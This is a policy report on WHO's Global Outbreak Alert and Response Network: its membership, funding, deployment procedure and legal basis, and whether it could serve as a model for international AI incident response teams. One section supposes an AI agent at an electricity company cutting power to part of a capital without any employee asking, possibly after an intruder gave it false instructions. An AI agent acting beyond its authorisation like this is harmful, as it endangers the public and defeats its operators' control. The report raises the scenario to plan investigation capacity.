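# GOARN and Deployable International Expert Teams as a Model for AI Incident Assistance

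## What GOARN is and how the question of AI assistance arises

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a group of institutions that lend experts to countries facing disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) founded it with partners in April 2000 and coordinates it from Geneva. GOARN now has over 310 members, including public health institutes, universities, laboratories and charities. The experts keep their jobs at home and usually deploy for weeks rather than years.

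Governments may come to need something similar for artificial intelligence. A country can suffer serious harm from an AI system and have no public employees who know how to investigate it, much as a health ministry can face an Ebola outbreak without a laboratory that can test for the virus. Whether GOARN is a good model for that situation depends a lot on why its founders designed it as they did.

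### What an outbreak response team does

Much of the early work is investigation. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through a population, look for cases and interview patients. They also list everyone each patient may have infected and check whether those people fall ill, which is called contact tracing. Laboratory staff test samples to find out what the disease is and who has it. Clinicians treat patients and advise hospitals on how to stop the infection spreading to nurses and other patients. Other team members talk to the public, and someone has to keep everyone working to one plan. The six technical areas in WHO's *National outbreak response handbook by the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2024) roughly follow this division. WHO chose them partly because GOARN had deployed those kinds of experts most often.

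One of GOARN's early large missions was to an Ebola outbreak around Gulu, in northern Uganda, in October 2000. Arthur (2002), in *The Role of Networks*, a set of slides from his time at WHO, counted 425 cases and 6,000 contacts spread over 30,000 square kilometres. The response included burial and ambulance teams as well as people testing samples, and it used radio and drama to reach the public. About 500 Ugandan staff and volunteers worked alongside 120 international staff from 22 institutions, who made up a little under a fifth of the workforce. The first samples had to be sent to South Africa for testing, but the international response then added specialised help, including the first field laboratory ever used for Ebola.

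Poverty is a large part of why some states lack the people to handle an outbreak. Heymann and Rodier (2001), in *Hot Spots in a Wired World*, observed that outbreaks occur most often in countries without the epidemiologists and laboratories to detect them quickly and contain them. Both men worked at WHO and were arguing for its new network, but their point is credible anyway, because the conditions that let a disease spread often also leave a ministry short of staff.

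A larger and better-staffed country can still struggle to respond to an outbreak. *Multinational Outbreak Investigations*, a chapter by Mahoney and Le Duc in a field manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes Nigeria's response when a Liberian diplomat arrived with Ebola in 2014. Nigeria had no plan for an imported case and nowhere safe to isolate patients, and federal and state officials were unsure who was responsible for what. Several plans for treatment centres circulated, but none were realistic. At one point, eight feverish contacts of the diplomat were living in the community with no suitable place to receive care. The health ministry then set up a command team using staff from its polio emergency centre, and that team turned an abandoned hospital ward into a stopgap treatment unit.

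Nigeria already employed people who could run the response, but it needed more isolation beds and a clear chain of command. Sending foreign experts with another plan would not obviously have helped. Mahoney and Le Duc therefore tell experts to accept a mission only if they have the skills for it and it comes with clear terms of reference, the written agreement on what a team is there to do.

### Why the founders chose a network

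According to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025), many organisations sent teams to outbreaks during the 1990s and nobody coordinated them. This anniversary account gives no examples and comes from the organisation that later took charge. The claim is still plausible, because a charity, a university and a foreign government each had their own reasons to go and their own people to report to.

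WHO had been working on an alternative since 1997. On 26 to 28 April 2000 it brought 121 representatives of 67 institutions to Geneva, and they agreed to form the network. Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, date the founding to the last day of that meeting. (The entry in WHO's staff manual puts the founding base at 60 institutions, so perhaps not everyone in the room joined at once.)

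They asked for a network of existing institutions rather than a new standing agency with its own corps of responders, for two reasons. The first was that, as one of Arthur's slides reads, "No single institution has all the capacity!" The Gulu operation supports this, since it needed everything from laboratory virology to burial teams. The second was money. Heymann and Rodier wrote that WHO could stretch its limited resources considerably by linking existing networks. Over 250 laboratories and institutes already had formal status as WHO collaborating centres, and WHO had 141 country offices that could receive a team on arrival.

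Another argument for lending experts probably matters more to anyone thinking of copying the design. Outbreaks are irregular, and each calls for a different mix of skills and languages, so a standing agency would have to hire for all of them and keep those people busy in the quiet months. A virologist lent by a working laboratory continues to practise virology there between outbreaks. The weakness of lending is that the network has only the people its members are willing to release, and members will be least willing when they face the same emergency at home.

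GOARN has three parts. Partner institutions supply the experts. An operational support team of WHO staff in Geneva runs the network day to day. A 21-member steering committee oversees its work and approves new partners. According to *GOARN*, a page of WHO's staff manual, partner institutions hold 20 of the committee's seats and WHO holds one.

### Only when a state asks

GOARN's founding rule is that missions go only at the invitation or request of the affected state. Under its guiding principles, of which there are currently ten, a team must fit its work into the national response and leave the country better prepared than it was. Partners with the right skills should get a fair chance to take part. The network also respects its members' independence, which matters to charities that would not want to appear to be working for any government. WHO now prefers strengthening a country's own staff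 to sending outsiders.

Alert and response, the two functions in GOARN's name, follow different rules. WHO does not need a government's permission to find out about an outbreak. By 2001 it was using a Canadian-built system that searched news sites and mailing lists for rumours of disease, and Heymann and Rodier reported that it picked up the first sign of 56% of the 578 outbreaks WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. In May 2001 WHO's member states agreed that it could act on such unofficial information. But WHO still had to confer with the government and secure its agreement before mounting an international response, even if it already knew the country was in trouble.

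Governments hesitate to ask for help, often for economic reasons. A government that asks is admitting that something is wrong, and other countries may respond by closing borders or cancelling orders. Heymann and Rodier put India's losses in trade and tourism from the 1994 plague epidemic at around $2 billion. The press covered that epidemic heavily and sometimes exaggerated it.

Uganda's government did not delay in 2000, but the formal request for international help still came a week after its investigation began. According to Arthur's chronology, two student nurses died in a Gulu hospital on Sunday 8 October, and the health ministry began investigating the next day. WHO's country office heard on Tuesday, and on Wednesday one of its officers went to Gulu with a ministry expert. On Friday a laboratory in South Africa reported Ebola, and WHO sent a message to its network partners. WHO offered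 to coordinate an international response on Saturday. The formal request came on Monday 16 October, and a team left Geneva that day.

The request came eight days after the nurses' deaths, and identifying the disease took five of those days. Heymann and Rodier's statement that a WHO-coordinated team was on the spot within 24 hours fits the Wednesday visit by people already in the country, so it should not be read as the time needed to bring in experts from abroad.

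### What an AI incident would look like

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or theft causes serious harm or a credible risk of it. Suppose a small country's electricity company plans grid repairs using an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself. One evening a third of the capital loses power. The company's records show that the agent's account sent the commands that cut the supply, and no employee had asked for that.

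The government would want to know quickly whether the agent misread an ordinary instruction, an intruder gave it a false one, or an intruder stole its password and sent the commands without involving the AI at all. The remedy depends on the cause. A stolen password needs replacing, but if the model is at fault, the agent may do the same thing again when the company switches it back on, and other companies using the same model, possibly in other countries, need a warning.

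Some of this is ordinary computer security, and the country may have people who can do it. Working out why a model acted as it did is a different job. Investigators would have to rebuild the situation in a safe copy of the system and run the agent many times with small changes to see which ones bring the behaviour back. A small state may well employ nobody who has done this, and the electricity company bought the agent so that it would not need such people.

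The government may lack evidence as well as skill. The electricity company has a record of the commands its equipment received, but the developer (the company that trained the model) or a firm that rents out computing power may hold the full record of what the model read and wrote that evening. The developer usually also holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody else can run a copy without them. If the developer is abroad, the government can ask for the records and weights but may have no practical way to force the developer to hand them over. Some developers publish their weights, which lets outsiders test the model, but they would still need the records from that evening.

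The comparison with disease is weakest here. In an outbreak, the patients and samples are inside the country that asks for help. Mahoney and Le Duc warn that sharing data or samples inappropriately is the fastest way for a field investigator to get sent home, and they advise putting every request to the health authorities in writing. The advice makes sense because the authorities control most of what the team needs to see. In the power-cut case, an invitation from the government would get a team into the electricity company's offices but would not give it access to the developer's logs.

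### The question in parts

Could a roster of technical AI responders, a list of vetted people who have agreed in advance to go when needed, do for AI incidents what GOARN does for outbreaks? Put like that, the question is too big to answer with anything but enthusiasm or a shrug. It breaks down into smaller ones on which a proposal can actually fail:

- Are there enough people with the skills who do not work for the developer under investigation, and would their employers release them at a few days' notice? GOARN could recruit from public health institutes that governments were already paying for.
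- Who has to ask, and who has to agree? The harm may fall in one state while the developer is based in another and the computers running the model stand in a third. GOARN's rule looks to the consent of the affected state, which may not be enough here.
- What would the team be able to see? A plan that gets good experts into the country but cannot get them logs, or any way of running the model, has not solved much.
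- How fast could help start? Eight days would be useless for getting the lights back on in the capital. It might be quite acceptable for deciding whether the agent should ever go back to work. Remote assistance, in which experts work through calls and secure access to data without travelling, could save some of that time, but only if somebody has agreed the access beforehand.
- Who pays, and for what? Borrowing experts avoids the cost of a standing corps. Somebody still has to fund the small permanent staff who keep the list current and answer the phone, including in years when nobody rings.

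## How institutions pool their experts and who pays

GOARN gets most of its labour free. An epidemiologist's university or health institute keeps paying her salary while she is on a mission, and her colleagues do her work until she returns. WHO pays for her flight and hotel. This arrangement explains much about who goes on missions, how long they stay and why some partners rarely send anyone.

### Who belongs

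Only institutions and networks can join GOARN. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), the terms it gives to people who offer to deploy, requires members to be not-for-profit and able to support outbreak alert and response. An expert with no tie to a partner institution cannot deploy through GOARN.

The not-for-profit condition probably excludes few of the experts a health network needs, because governments, universities and charities employ most outbreak investigators. The same rule would exclude AI developers and commercial security firms from a roster of AI responders.

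Some of GOARN's members are networks. About 13 years after its founding, GOARN had 153 member institutions and 37 member networks, and those networks together had another 355 members. Australia's ARM Network, which is built around a master's programme in applied epidemiology, now sends a lot of people. A network like this can reach people who work for many different employers, though it presumably still has to persuade each employer to release them for deployment.

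The number of partners is therefore only a loose guide to how many people GOARN can call on. It has still grown quickly. It was 310 at the end of 2024, and WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026) reports that it had passed 390 by August 2026. WHO's *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) strategy 2022-2026* (2023) still listed mapping the partners' capacities as work to be done, more than 20 years after GOARN was founded.

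Each partner names one or more focal points, who receive GOARN's requests, look for suitable colleagues and put them forward. The role is usually a small part of someone's job, and I expect a network would quickly notice when that person loses interest or moves on.

Keeping partners engaged takes paid staff. Salmon, Christopherson and Williams (2024), in *Beyond deployments*, describe how Australia's foreign ministry paid for GOARN posts in two WHO regional offices. From February 2020 the officer in the Western Pacific office helped 21 new partners to join, nine of them Australian. (Salmon held that post herself, so this is an insider's account, but the new partners are there to be counted.)

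The same officer helped move GOARN's introductory course online when the pandemic stopped travel. Since February 2020, 380 people have completed it and another 34 have trained as trainers. GOARN had earlier found that its partners employed plenty of epidemiologists and microbiologists but few people who had run an international team, so in 2005 the partners and WHO started a course in leading one.

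Training matters more for a lending network than for a standing team, because the network's experts rarely deploy more than once. In the Western Pacific records that Salmon and Effler analysed, only 40 of 349 people went on more than one mission, and the maximum was six.

### What the steering committee can decide

Formally, the partners run GOARN, since they hold 20 of the 21 steering committee seats. Partners elect the members, and Australia's representative joined in 2022 for a four-year term. The chair need not come from a rich country's health agency. UK-PHRST's *Ed Newman appointed GOARN Steering Committee co-chair* names a chair from the Eastern Mediterranean Public Health Network (EMPHNET), with deputies from the British government's outbreak team and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

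According to GOARN's website, the committee approves the work plan, the admission of new members and the terms of reference of technical working groups. It also monitors the plan's progress and speaks for the network in public. These powers let the committee shape the network's development but give it very little control over a particular mission, because WHO's staff issue the request and sign the contracts, and each partner decides whether to release its own people.

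In its early meetings, the committee reviewed field missions and suggested changes for the next ones. Then the missions multiplied, money for frequent meetings ran short, and the committee turned mainly to advising on the network's development.

Once an expert arrives in a country, WHO is in charge. Under the 2018 terms, the home institution agrees that its employee will work as a member of the WHO team, under the leadership of the health ministry and the supervision of WHO's representative or team leader. She must put the WHO office's procedures above her employer's, and she needs WHO's clearance before publishing a scientific paper about the mission.

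A health minister in the middle of an outbreak has good reason to want this, because thirty visitors who each report to a different university would be a burden. But the clearance rule also gives the organisation coordinating the response a say over what the people best placed to criticise it can publish, which is hard to reconcile with GOARN's promise to respect its partners' independence.

The partners do not seem to mind the arrangement much. In an independent evaluation in 2011, most thought the balance between the network's independence and its integration into WHO was about right, and most regarded WHO as the dominant partner. I would not rely too heavily on these answers, because an institution that disliked the arrangement could stop offering people and would then have little reason to spend time on an evaluation.

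The countries that receive the teams have had less say than the institutions that send them. To prepare the 2022–2026 strategy, GOARN's planners interviewed 28 people, held workshops for partners and surveyed focal points, getting 76 responses from a network that then had more than 270 partners. WHO concedes in the strategy that the planners did not specifically seek countries' opinions. Health ministries can join GOARN, so some recipients have a say, but a ministry that has never joined and might need a team has no obvious way to say what would be useful.

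### Who pays for a deployment

WHO gives each expert a short-term consultant contract with a nominal value of one US dollar. The contract brings the expert under WHO's insurance and the United Nations security system. Arranging it takes time, and UK-PHRST (2021), the British team, told its staff to expect considerable paperwork, to prepare what they could in advance and not to travel until the contract was in place.

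The home institution continues to pay the expert's salary and benefits and maintains her normal health and accident insurance. It is also supposed to find someone to cover her work, which is known as backfilling. WHO pays for an economy-class flight and a daily allowance for accommodation, food and local transport.

Deployment through GOARN is one of several ways WHO gets outside help in an emergency. WHO's *Entitlements for non-staff on emergency deployment* compares them. The standby partners in the table below are organisations that lend WHO personnel under separate agreements.

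| Type of deployment | Who bears the cost of salary | Who bears the cost of travel to the country and living there | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOARN expert | Home institution | WHO | 4–6 weeks at first |
| Standby partner, free loan | Standby partner | Standby partner | 3–6 months at first |
| Standby partner, reimbursed loan | WHO, plus a 7% management fee | WHO | 3–6 months at first |
| Individual consultant | WHO | WHO | Up to 22 months in any 24 |
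| United Nations Volunteer | WHO | WHO | 3–12 months |

GOARN's loans are the shortest in the table, which makes sense because the employer keeps paying the expert's salary during the loan. A standby partner that lends experts for free pays more than a GOARN partner does, because it also covers travel and living costs.

WHO's insurance is fairly thin. It covers up to $50,000 per event for an accident or emergency illness, of which no more than $10,000 can go on emergency evacuation or repatriation. An emergency illness is one that threatens life, needs treatment within 48 hours and leaves the patient unfit to travel. For any other illness, an expert depends on her own insurance or her employer's. The war and terrorism cover excludes nuclear, chemical and biological risks. A small university could reasonably hesitate to send an expert on these terms, even if it were happy to pay her salary.

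An extra expert costs WHO little. Under the 2018 terms, the insurance premium was $1.30 a day, so the flight and living allowance make up most of the bill. WHO pays no retainer between outbreaks.

The value of the donated time is easy to overestimate. GOARN's 121,000 days in the field come to about 331 years of work. WHO's insurance terms put annual pay at P4, a United Nations professional grade, at $171,868 as of 2022. At that rate, all 331 years would be worth about $57 million, or $2.3 million a year. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the cost of covering for experts while they are away, and not every expert would earn that much, but the true figure is unlikely to be many times higher.

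A government could therefore afford the same number of working days. But $2.3 million would hire only about 13 people, who could not cover the same range of skills and languages.

GOARN borrows its experts from partners, which can decline any request without giving a good reason. WHO lists the length of deployments and the lack of reimbursement for experts' time among the common barriers to partners' participation. Salmon and Effler also question whether the model is sustainable in large or prolonged emergencies.

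Money can solve part of this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries asked for experts to stay longer than GOARN's usual four to eight weeks, and Australia topped up the incomes of Australians who could not otherwise have gone. Salmon and colleagues say no other institutional partner did so. It seems a cheap fix for a known problem, and I am surprised other partners did not adopt it.

The rule that employers pay also favours rich employers. Partners outside the Western Pacific sent people there 182 times between 2000 and 2024. Eight of those deployments came from Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt and Jordan, and the rest came from Europe, Russia and North America. Some of this must reflect where the specialists are, but an institute that struggles to fill its own posts will find it hard to pay both an epidemiologist who is abroad and someone to cover her work.

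### How much help the network has provided

Between April 2000 and December 2024, GOARN deployed 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries and areas, for a total of about 121,000 person-days. That is an average of about 20 experts per operation and 33 days per expert. On an average day, 13 people were in the field.

An average of thirteen is small for a network of several hundred institutions, and few days are close to it because it combines quiet months with a few enormous emergencies. For example, two people from the Western Pacific went to Mongolia for a measles outbreak in 2024, while the region's records for SARS in 2003 list 78 deployments.

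These totals are less exact than they look. Slides by Loi, a member of WHO's operational support team, give similar figures for the same years: about 3,600 deployments, 119 countries and 117,000 person-days. But Loi counts deployments, while Salmon and Effler count experts. Since some experts deployed several times, the two numbers should not be almost equal. Most likely, 3,635 is the number of deployments, and the number of individual experts is somewhat lower.

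The network has become much busier. In roughly its first 13 years, it made 1,471 deployments totalling 31,629 person-days, according to figures published in 2014. That is about 21 days per deployment and seven people in the field on an average day. Subtracting these figures from the 2024 totals leaves about 2,160 deployments and 89,000 person-days for the later period, or 41 days per deployment and around 20 people in the field on an average day. The West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19 both fall mostly or wholly in that period. Better record-keeping may also account for some of the rise, because Salmon and Effler warn that the early records may be incomplete.

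Salmon and Effler's regional breakdown covers 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific. Half of these, 204, were for epidemiology and surveillance, and 53 were for laboratory work. Fewer were for risk communication, logistics and coordination. Nobody has published a breakdown of the global total by partner in the same detail.

Salmon and Effler describe epidemiology as the most requested skill, but their figures count only the people who were deployed. An unfilled request for three logisticians, for example, would not be counted. So it is hard to say whether countries mostly want epidemiologists or GOARN's partners mostly have epidemiologists to offer.

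A few partners do much of the work. Sixty-four took part in the 408 deployments, and the top five supplied 157 of them:

- WHO's own regional office for the Western Pacific, with 39
- the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with 38
- the ARM Network, with 30
- Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases, with 26
- the GOARN secretariat in Switzerland, with 24

Two of the five are parts of WHO. With its other offices included, WHO accounts for 69 deployments, or about one in six, so the network relies on its coordinator to provide people as well as to pay for their flights.

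At least ten of the 24 Australian partners on Salmon and Effler's membership list do not appear among the institutions that sent someone. Several of the 24 joined only after 2020 and have had little time to do so. Still, anyone judging a proposal for a roster should give much more weight to how many members will have sent someone by the end of the third year than to how many sign up at the launch.

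### Other ways to keep experts ready

An AI incident assistance program could keep a list of individual experts instead of working through institutions. WHO already hires consultants this way, at emergency rates. A consultant can stay for many months, and a self-employed one doesn't need an employer's permission. But WHO then has to pay the consultant, and it loses the check of having a serious institution vouch for each candidate. A consultant with a full-time job elsewhere still needs her employer to release her.

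The CDC solved this more neatly by listing its own employees. In *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security*, Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues (2017) explain that the agency had no formal pool of trained, on-call responders when Ebola reached West Africa. It still managed about 2,000 mobilisations and 80,000 person-days by March 2016. That is two-thirds of GOARN's total for nearly 25 years, although the two counts overlap because some CDC staff went through GOARN.

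The effort strained the agency. Staff typically went for 30 days, and the constant rotation kept them from building relationships with the governments and organisations they worked with. Longer stays would have hurt the programmes they had left. GOARN probably has the same problem with rotation, since its median deployment in the Western Pacific lasted 27 days.

In June 2015 the CDC launched its Global Rapid Response Team. The team has 18 dedicated responders, who can leave immediately and stay for up to six months, and more than 400 surge staff, who have ordinary jobs around the agency and are on call for two months each year. Surge staff avoid months when they have important work or family plans, and their supervisors approve the on-call months in advance. The organisers schedule at least 50 people to be on call at any time and spread languages and technical skills across the calendar.

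I think advance approval is the best idea in the design. Under GOARN's system, a manager first hears about a deployment once an emergency has begun, and has to decide within days whether she can spare someone. The CDC's managers make that decision months earlier, when it is much easier to say yes.

The team can move quickly. Its first responders left for Haiti two days after Hurricane Matthew struck the country on 4 October 2016. The CDC had an office there, and many of the responders had worked in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, which made a fast response easier. The team's weak point was languages. It did not have enough Portuguese speakers for a yellow fever outbreak in Angola, so it sent some Spanish speakers instead.

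From September 2015 to December 2016, the team recorded 291 mobilisations and 10,148 person-days, or about 21 people at work on an average day. That average overstates its presence abroad, because the Zika epidemic took up most of that time and staff spent more than half of their Zika days in the CDC's emergency centre in Atlanta. Without the Atlanta days, the average falls to between 13 and 14, about the same as GOARN's. By June 2017, the totals had passed 420 mobilisations and 14,000 person-days, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions* (Tappero, Cassell and colleagues, 2017).

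Congress gave the CDC $1.2 billion in December 2014 to end the Ebola epidemic and speed up preparedness work abroad. That money paid for far more than one team, so it doesn't indicate what this team costs. At the P4 rate used earlier, 18 full-time responders would cost about $3.1 million a year, not counting travel or the cost of training the other 400.

Britain instead set up its Public Health Rapid Support Team as a partnership between a government agency, originally Public Health England, and a group of universities led by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The team responds to outbreaks, does research on them and trains people in poorer countries. The research and training give its members work between emergencies, which addresses an obvious objection to keeping a standing team.

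*An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* (Raftery, Hossain and Palmer, 2021) traces how Britain's outbreak response team came about. The team has its own experts, so hospitals and health agencies do not have to cover for absent staff whenever an outbreak starts. The overseas aid budget pays for these experts, so they do not compete with the National Health Service for money. It also helped that the team was easy to explain to voters. One health department official thought that sending British experts to deal with plague was "an easier story to tell" than most aid spending.

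Even so, the team was slow to set up. The prime minister announced it in June 2015, and it took a year and a half to establish and three years to become fully operational. An AI roster that starts from nothing would probably take a similar time, unless it uses an existing organisation's contracts and insurance.

Raftery and colleagues interviewed 19 people, including the team's own founders, managers and members, and Raftery worked at the university that leads the academic side. Their enthusiasm for the model is therefore weak evidence that it works well. I trust them more on the delays, which they had no reason to exaggerate.

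National teams have a drawback that gets little attention in either of these accounts. The CDC belongs to one government and decides for itself which requests to meet, so a state on bad terms with the United States may not want CDC staff, or may not get them. GOARN reduces this problem by putting staff from many countries into one WHO team. Both national teams also send people through GOARN, so a country can build a standing team for itself and still lend it to a network.

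The newest scheme is the Global Health Emergency Corps. WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* dates its launch to the 2023 World Health Assembly. *Introducing WHO’s Global Health Emergency Corps (GHEC) Framework*, from the International Association of National Public Health Institutes (IANPHI), describes the Corps as the experts who already manage emergencies in ministries and agencies, together with the network that connects them. These experts stay in their jobs, and the framework offers common principles for organising, training and linking them.

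The Corps draws on GOARN and does not replace it. *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024) presents GOARN as one of the contributing mechanisms, alongside emergency medical teams, which treat patients. For someone designing a roster, the Corps is mainly useful as a reminder that visiting experts need somebody to work with. A better roster in Geneva will not help much if the ministry has no one who can receive a team and give it a task.

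### Less money and a new kind of gap

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO. This threatens both the money and the experts GOARN relies on, because the US had been one of WHO's largest funders and the CDC one of the network's most active partners. In the Western Pacific records, US institutions supplied 39 of the 182 deployments from outside the region, and 38 of those 39 came from the CDC. EMPHNET's *Evaluation of WHO’s coordination in health emergencies helps guide humanitarian reforms* reports that funding for humanitarian action also fell by more than 50% around 2024 and 2025, though this figure covers aid in general, not GOARN's own budget.

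The detailed deployment figures stop in December 2024, just before all this, so they don't show how much damage it did. By early September 2026, partners in the Western Pacific had supported nine experts on six missions that year, including a measles response in Viet Nam and an HIV response in Fiji. Institutions in the region averaged about nine deployments a year from 2000 to 2024, a period that includes SARS and COVID-19. The region's partners have evidently not stopped sending people, but it is unclear whether they could make up for the CDC in a large epidemic, since nine people from 94 partner institutions does not suggest much spare capacity.

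The nine experts worked in the usual outbreak fields of epidemiology, surveillance and clinical care. When the region's partners met in South Korea that month, they also considered other emergencies. More than 100 people from 56 institutions reviewed their combined expertise and chose three areas to strengthen: water, sanitation and environmental health; biological and nuclear emergencies; and cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure. WHO describes the third area as protecting essential systems, including healthcare networks, from digital disruption.

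This regional meeting produced a commitment to work on the gap, but no team. Still, it is notable that epidemiologists and health officials put cybersecurity on the list. A hospital that loses its patient records to a cyberattack has a health emergency, but a public health institute is unlikely to employ people who can recover them. GOARN would need new members that employ such specialists, and its not-for-profit rule excludes the commercial firms where many of them work.

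## How a team is requested, chosen and sent

No single body can send a GOARN team. The affected state has to want help, and each expert's employer has to release her. WHO then has to give her a contract, and the United Nations security department has to clear her travel. Most of these bodies can stop a deployment by taking too long to answer.

The procedure comes from version 3.5 of GOARN's operations manual, dated January 2020. That version still seems to be in use, since WHO's staff manual referred readers to it in October 2023 and Loi (2025), in *IOA Network Session*, describes much the same steps.

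### What the law allows

The legal basis for a mission is Article 13 of the International Health Regulations (IHR), treaty-like rules that bind 196 countries and cover how states and WHO detect, report and respond to health threats. The original text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), requires WHO to help with the response when a state asks, and the help can include international teams of experts. States are not required to ask. Article 13 does not mention GOARN, which is WHO's usual way of finding the experts.

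The article also covers a declared "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's director-general consults the affected state before declaring one, but can declare it even if the two still disagree after 48 hours. WHO may then offer further assistance, such as experts to help assess on site how serious the risk is and whether the control measures are adequate. If the state declines, WHO cannot send a team.

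Article 10 requires WHO to act earlier than Article 13 does, without waiting for a request or a declaration. When WHO hears of an event that might become an international emergency, it must ask the state to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO must also offer to work with the state on assessing the danger, and the offer can include help from abroad.

If a state turns down that offer, WHO "may" under the 2005 text tell other states what it knows, provided the risk to public health is large enough. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains a stronger version, in which WHO "should" tell them. The possibility of disclosure is probably the most effective pressure WHO has on a government that fears closed borders and cancelled orders, though it did not bring quick access to China during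 COVID-19.

The amendments also changed Article 13 so that WHO now helps either when a state asks or when it accepts WHO's offer. A health minister may find it easier to accept an offer than to announce that her country needs help.

Under another new paragraph, states that have experts to lend undertake to support a WHO-led response when WHO or another state asks, subject to their own laws and available resources. They were previously told only that they "should" support such a response as far as possible. A state can still cite a lack of resources, and the undertaking does not directly bind a charity or a private university. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 countries.

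### From a rumour to a request

The procedure starts when WHO records an event that might threaten international public health. WHO alone decides whether to record an event, but a government can slow the next step by giving vague answers.

WHO then assesses the risk. If the result justifies it, the operational support team alerts the partners' focal points that a request may follow. Nobody travels at this stage, but the focal points can start working out who speaks the language and who is free next month.

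The affected state must decide to request assistance. Its health authorities ask for help through WHO, and the operational support team drafts a notice of the skills required, the place and the length of stay. The WHO offices running the response must then clear the notice, which can involve the country office, the regional office and headquarters in Geneva. WHO also agrees the terms of reference with the health authorities in advance, both for the mission and for each expert.

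The government can prevent a deployment by not requesting one. WHO's own offices can delay the notice, and they have some reason to be careful about its wording. A request for someone who speaks French and has supervised contact tracing in a rural district will bring in fewer names than a request for "an epidemiologist", but more of them will be useful.

WHO sometimes starts looking for people without waiting for the state. It can send partners a preliminary call asking them to identify experts who might be needed later. But focal points may do this work for a mission that never happens, and partners have limited tolerance for that.

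Partners can also lend people to WHO's headquarters, and this route is simpler. The incident manager (the person in charge of WHO's response) or a department director in Geneva approves the posting after checking that it is needed. The expert works as a temporary adviser, normally for up to 60 days and exceptionally for 90 days in any 180. WHO's rules for these postings do not mention approval by the affected state, which makes sense for someone analysing data in Switzerland.

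### Choosing the experts

The focal point circulates each request and uploads to GOARN's online platform the CVs of colleagues who fit the job, speak the language and can stay long enough. WHO's 2018 terms also let experts nominate themselves, while in Loi's slides the focal point nominates them. Either way, the employer has to agree, and it can block a candidate before WHO sees her name.

Offers have to go through the platform, and WHO asks people not to email them to the operational support team. Each offer has to give the dates when the expert is free and the longest she can stay. Her CV has to describe the tasks she did in earlier jobs, because a title such as "senior epidemiologist" is little evidence that someone can run a contact-tracing team.

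The operational support team screens the offers first. It can reject anyone who fails an essential requirement, and WHO tells people without the required language not to apply. The remaining candidates then go through a technical review of their ability to do the work. The WHO country office and the national authorities give the final approval, and either can turn a candidate down.

According to Loi's slides, the authorities of the requesting country make the selection. This fits the manual if WHO first shortens the list and the ministry picks from the remaining names. It is less clear how much choosing the ministry does in practice. A ministry in the middle of an Ebola outbreak has little time to compare CVs, and it probably accepts most of the names WHO recommends. The right to refuse still matters, since a government may have political reasons for not wanting experts from a particular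 country.

Only successful candidates get a confirmation email. In its terms, WHO asks everyone else to be patient about feedback. This is understandable in an emergency but risky for a network that depends on goodwill, because a focal point who has persuaded managers to release their staff and then hears nothing will find it harder to persuade them next time.

### Contract, travel and work

Once WHO approves an expert, it assigns one of its human resources staff to handle her paperwork. She needs a medical check-up from her own doctor and must complete WHO's online training and two online UN security courses. The UN security department must also clear the trip. A doctor or a security officer can therefore stop a deployment that everyone else has approved.

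A visa office can also delay a deployment. The health ministry may urgently want the expert, but another part of the same government usually decides who may enter the country. A coordinator in Geneva can do little except ask the ministry to follow up with that office.

Experts can do some of these tasks in advance, such as the online security courses. A partner that keeps five people trained and holding valid passports is more useful in the first week than one that has fifty willing people with neither training nor valid passports.

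After a briefing, the expert joins the incident management team, the group that runs the response day to day. She has to follow UN security rules as well as the team's instructions. She cannot go to a village that those rules put off limits, even if the team needs her there. WHO can ask her to stay past the end of her contract, but her employer has to agree.

At the end, the expert writes a mission report and attends a debriefing. Her employer has already agreed to give her time for later reviews. The health ministry, WHO and GOARN's partners can usually read the report, but the incident manager must clear it first. This requirement, like WHO's clearance of scientific papers, may discourage criticism. Anyone copying the procedure should therefore give experts a second way to report problems.

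The last step is to close the operation, and by then most contracts have expired. A mission requires the state's consent throughout, so the government can ask the team to leave earlier.

### The Ebola outbreak of May 2018

The manual illustrates the early steps with an outbreak in Équateur, a north-western province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to WHO's *Democratic Republic of Congo* (2018), the provincial health division reported on 3 May 2018 that 21 people in the Ikoko-Impenge area had developed fever and signs of bleeding, and that 17 of them had already died in the community.

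A health ministry team reached the area on 5 May with support from WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières. It found five people who were still ill and took samples from each, which were sent for testing on 6 May. On 8 May the ministry declared an Ebola outbreak, the country's ninth in about four decades, and WHO alerted GOARN's partners the same day.

WHO had helped to investigate on site three days before the partners received that alert. The delay is easy to defend. Until the laboratory had a result, WHO could only have shared a suspicion with several hundred institutions, and the information came from a government that had not yet made it public.

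On 11 May, while a formal request was still pending, WHO sent out its preliminary call, asking partners to identify experts the country might draw on, depending on the scale of the outbreak. WHO's offices were still working out what the response needed. The operational support team promised to tell partners if the ministry asked for help.

The Congolese government had dealt with Ebola only a year earlier, in May 2017. The *Strategic Response Plan for the Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2018) describes national and provincial teams already investigating cases and tracing contacts in Bikoro, the nearest town with a general hospital. A ministry with its own people at work may reasonably want to know what they lack before it asks for foreign experts, so the missing request does not show that the government was indecisive.

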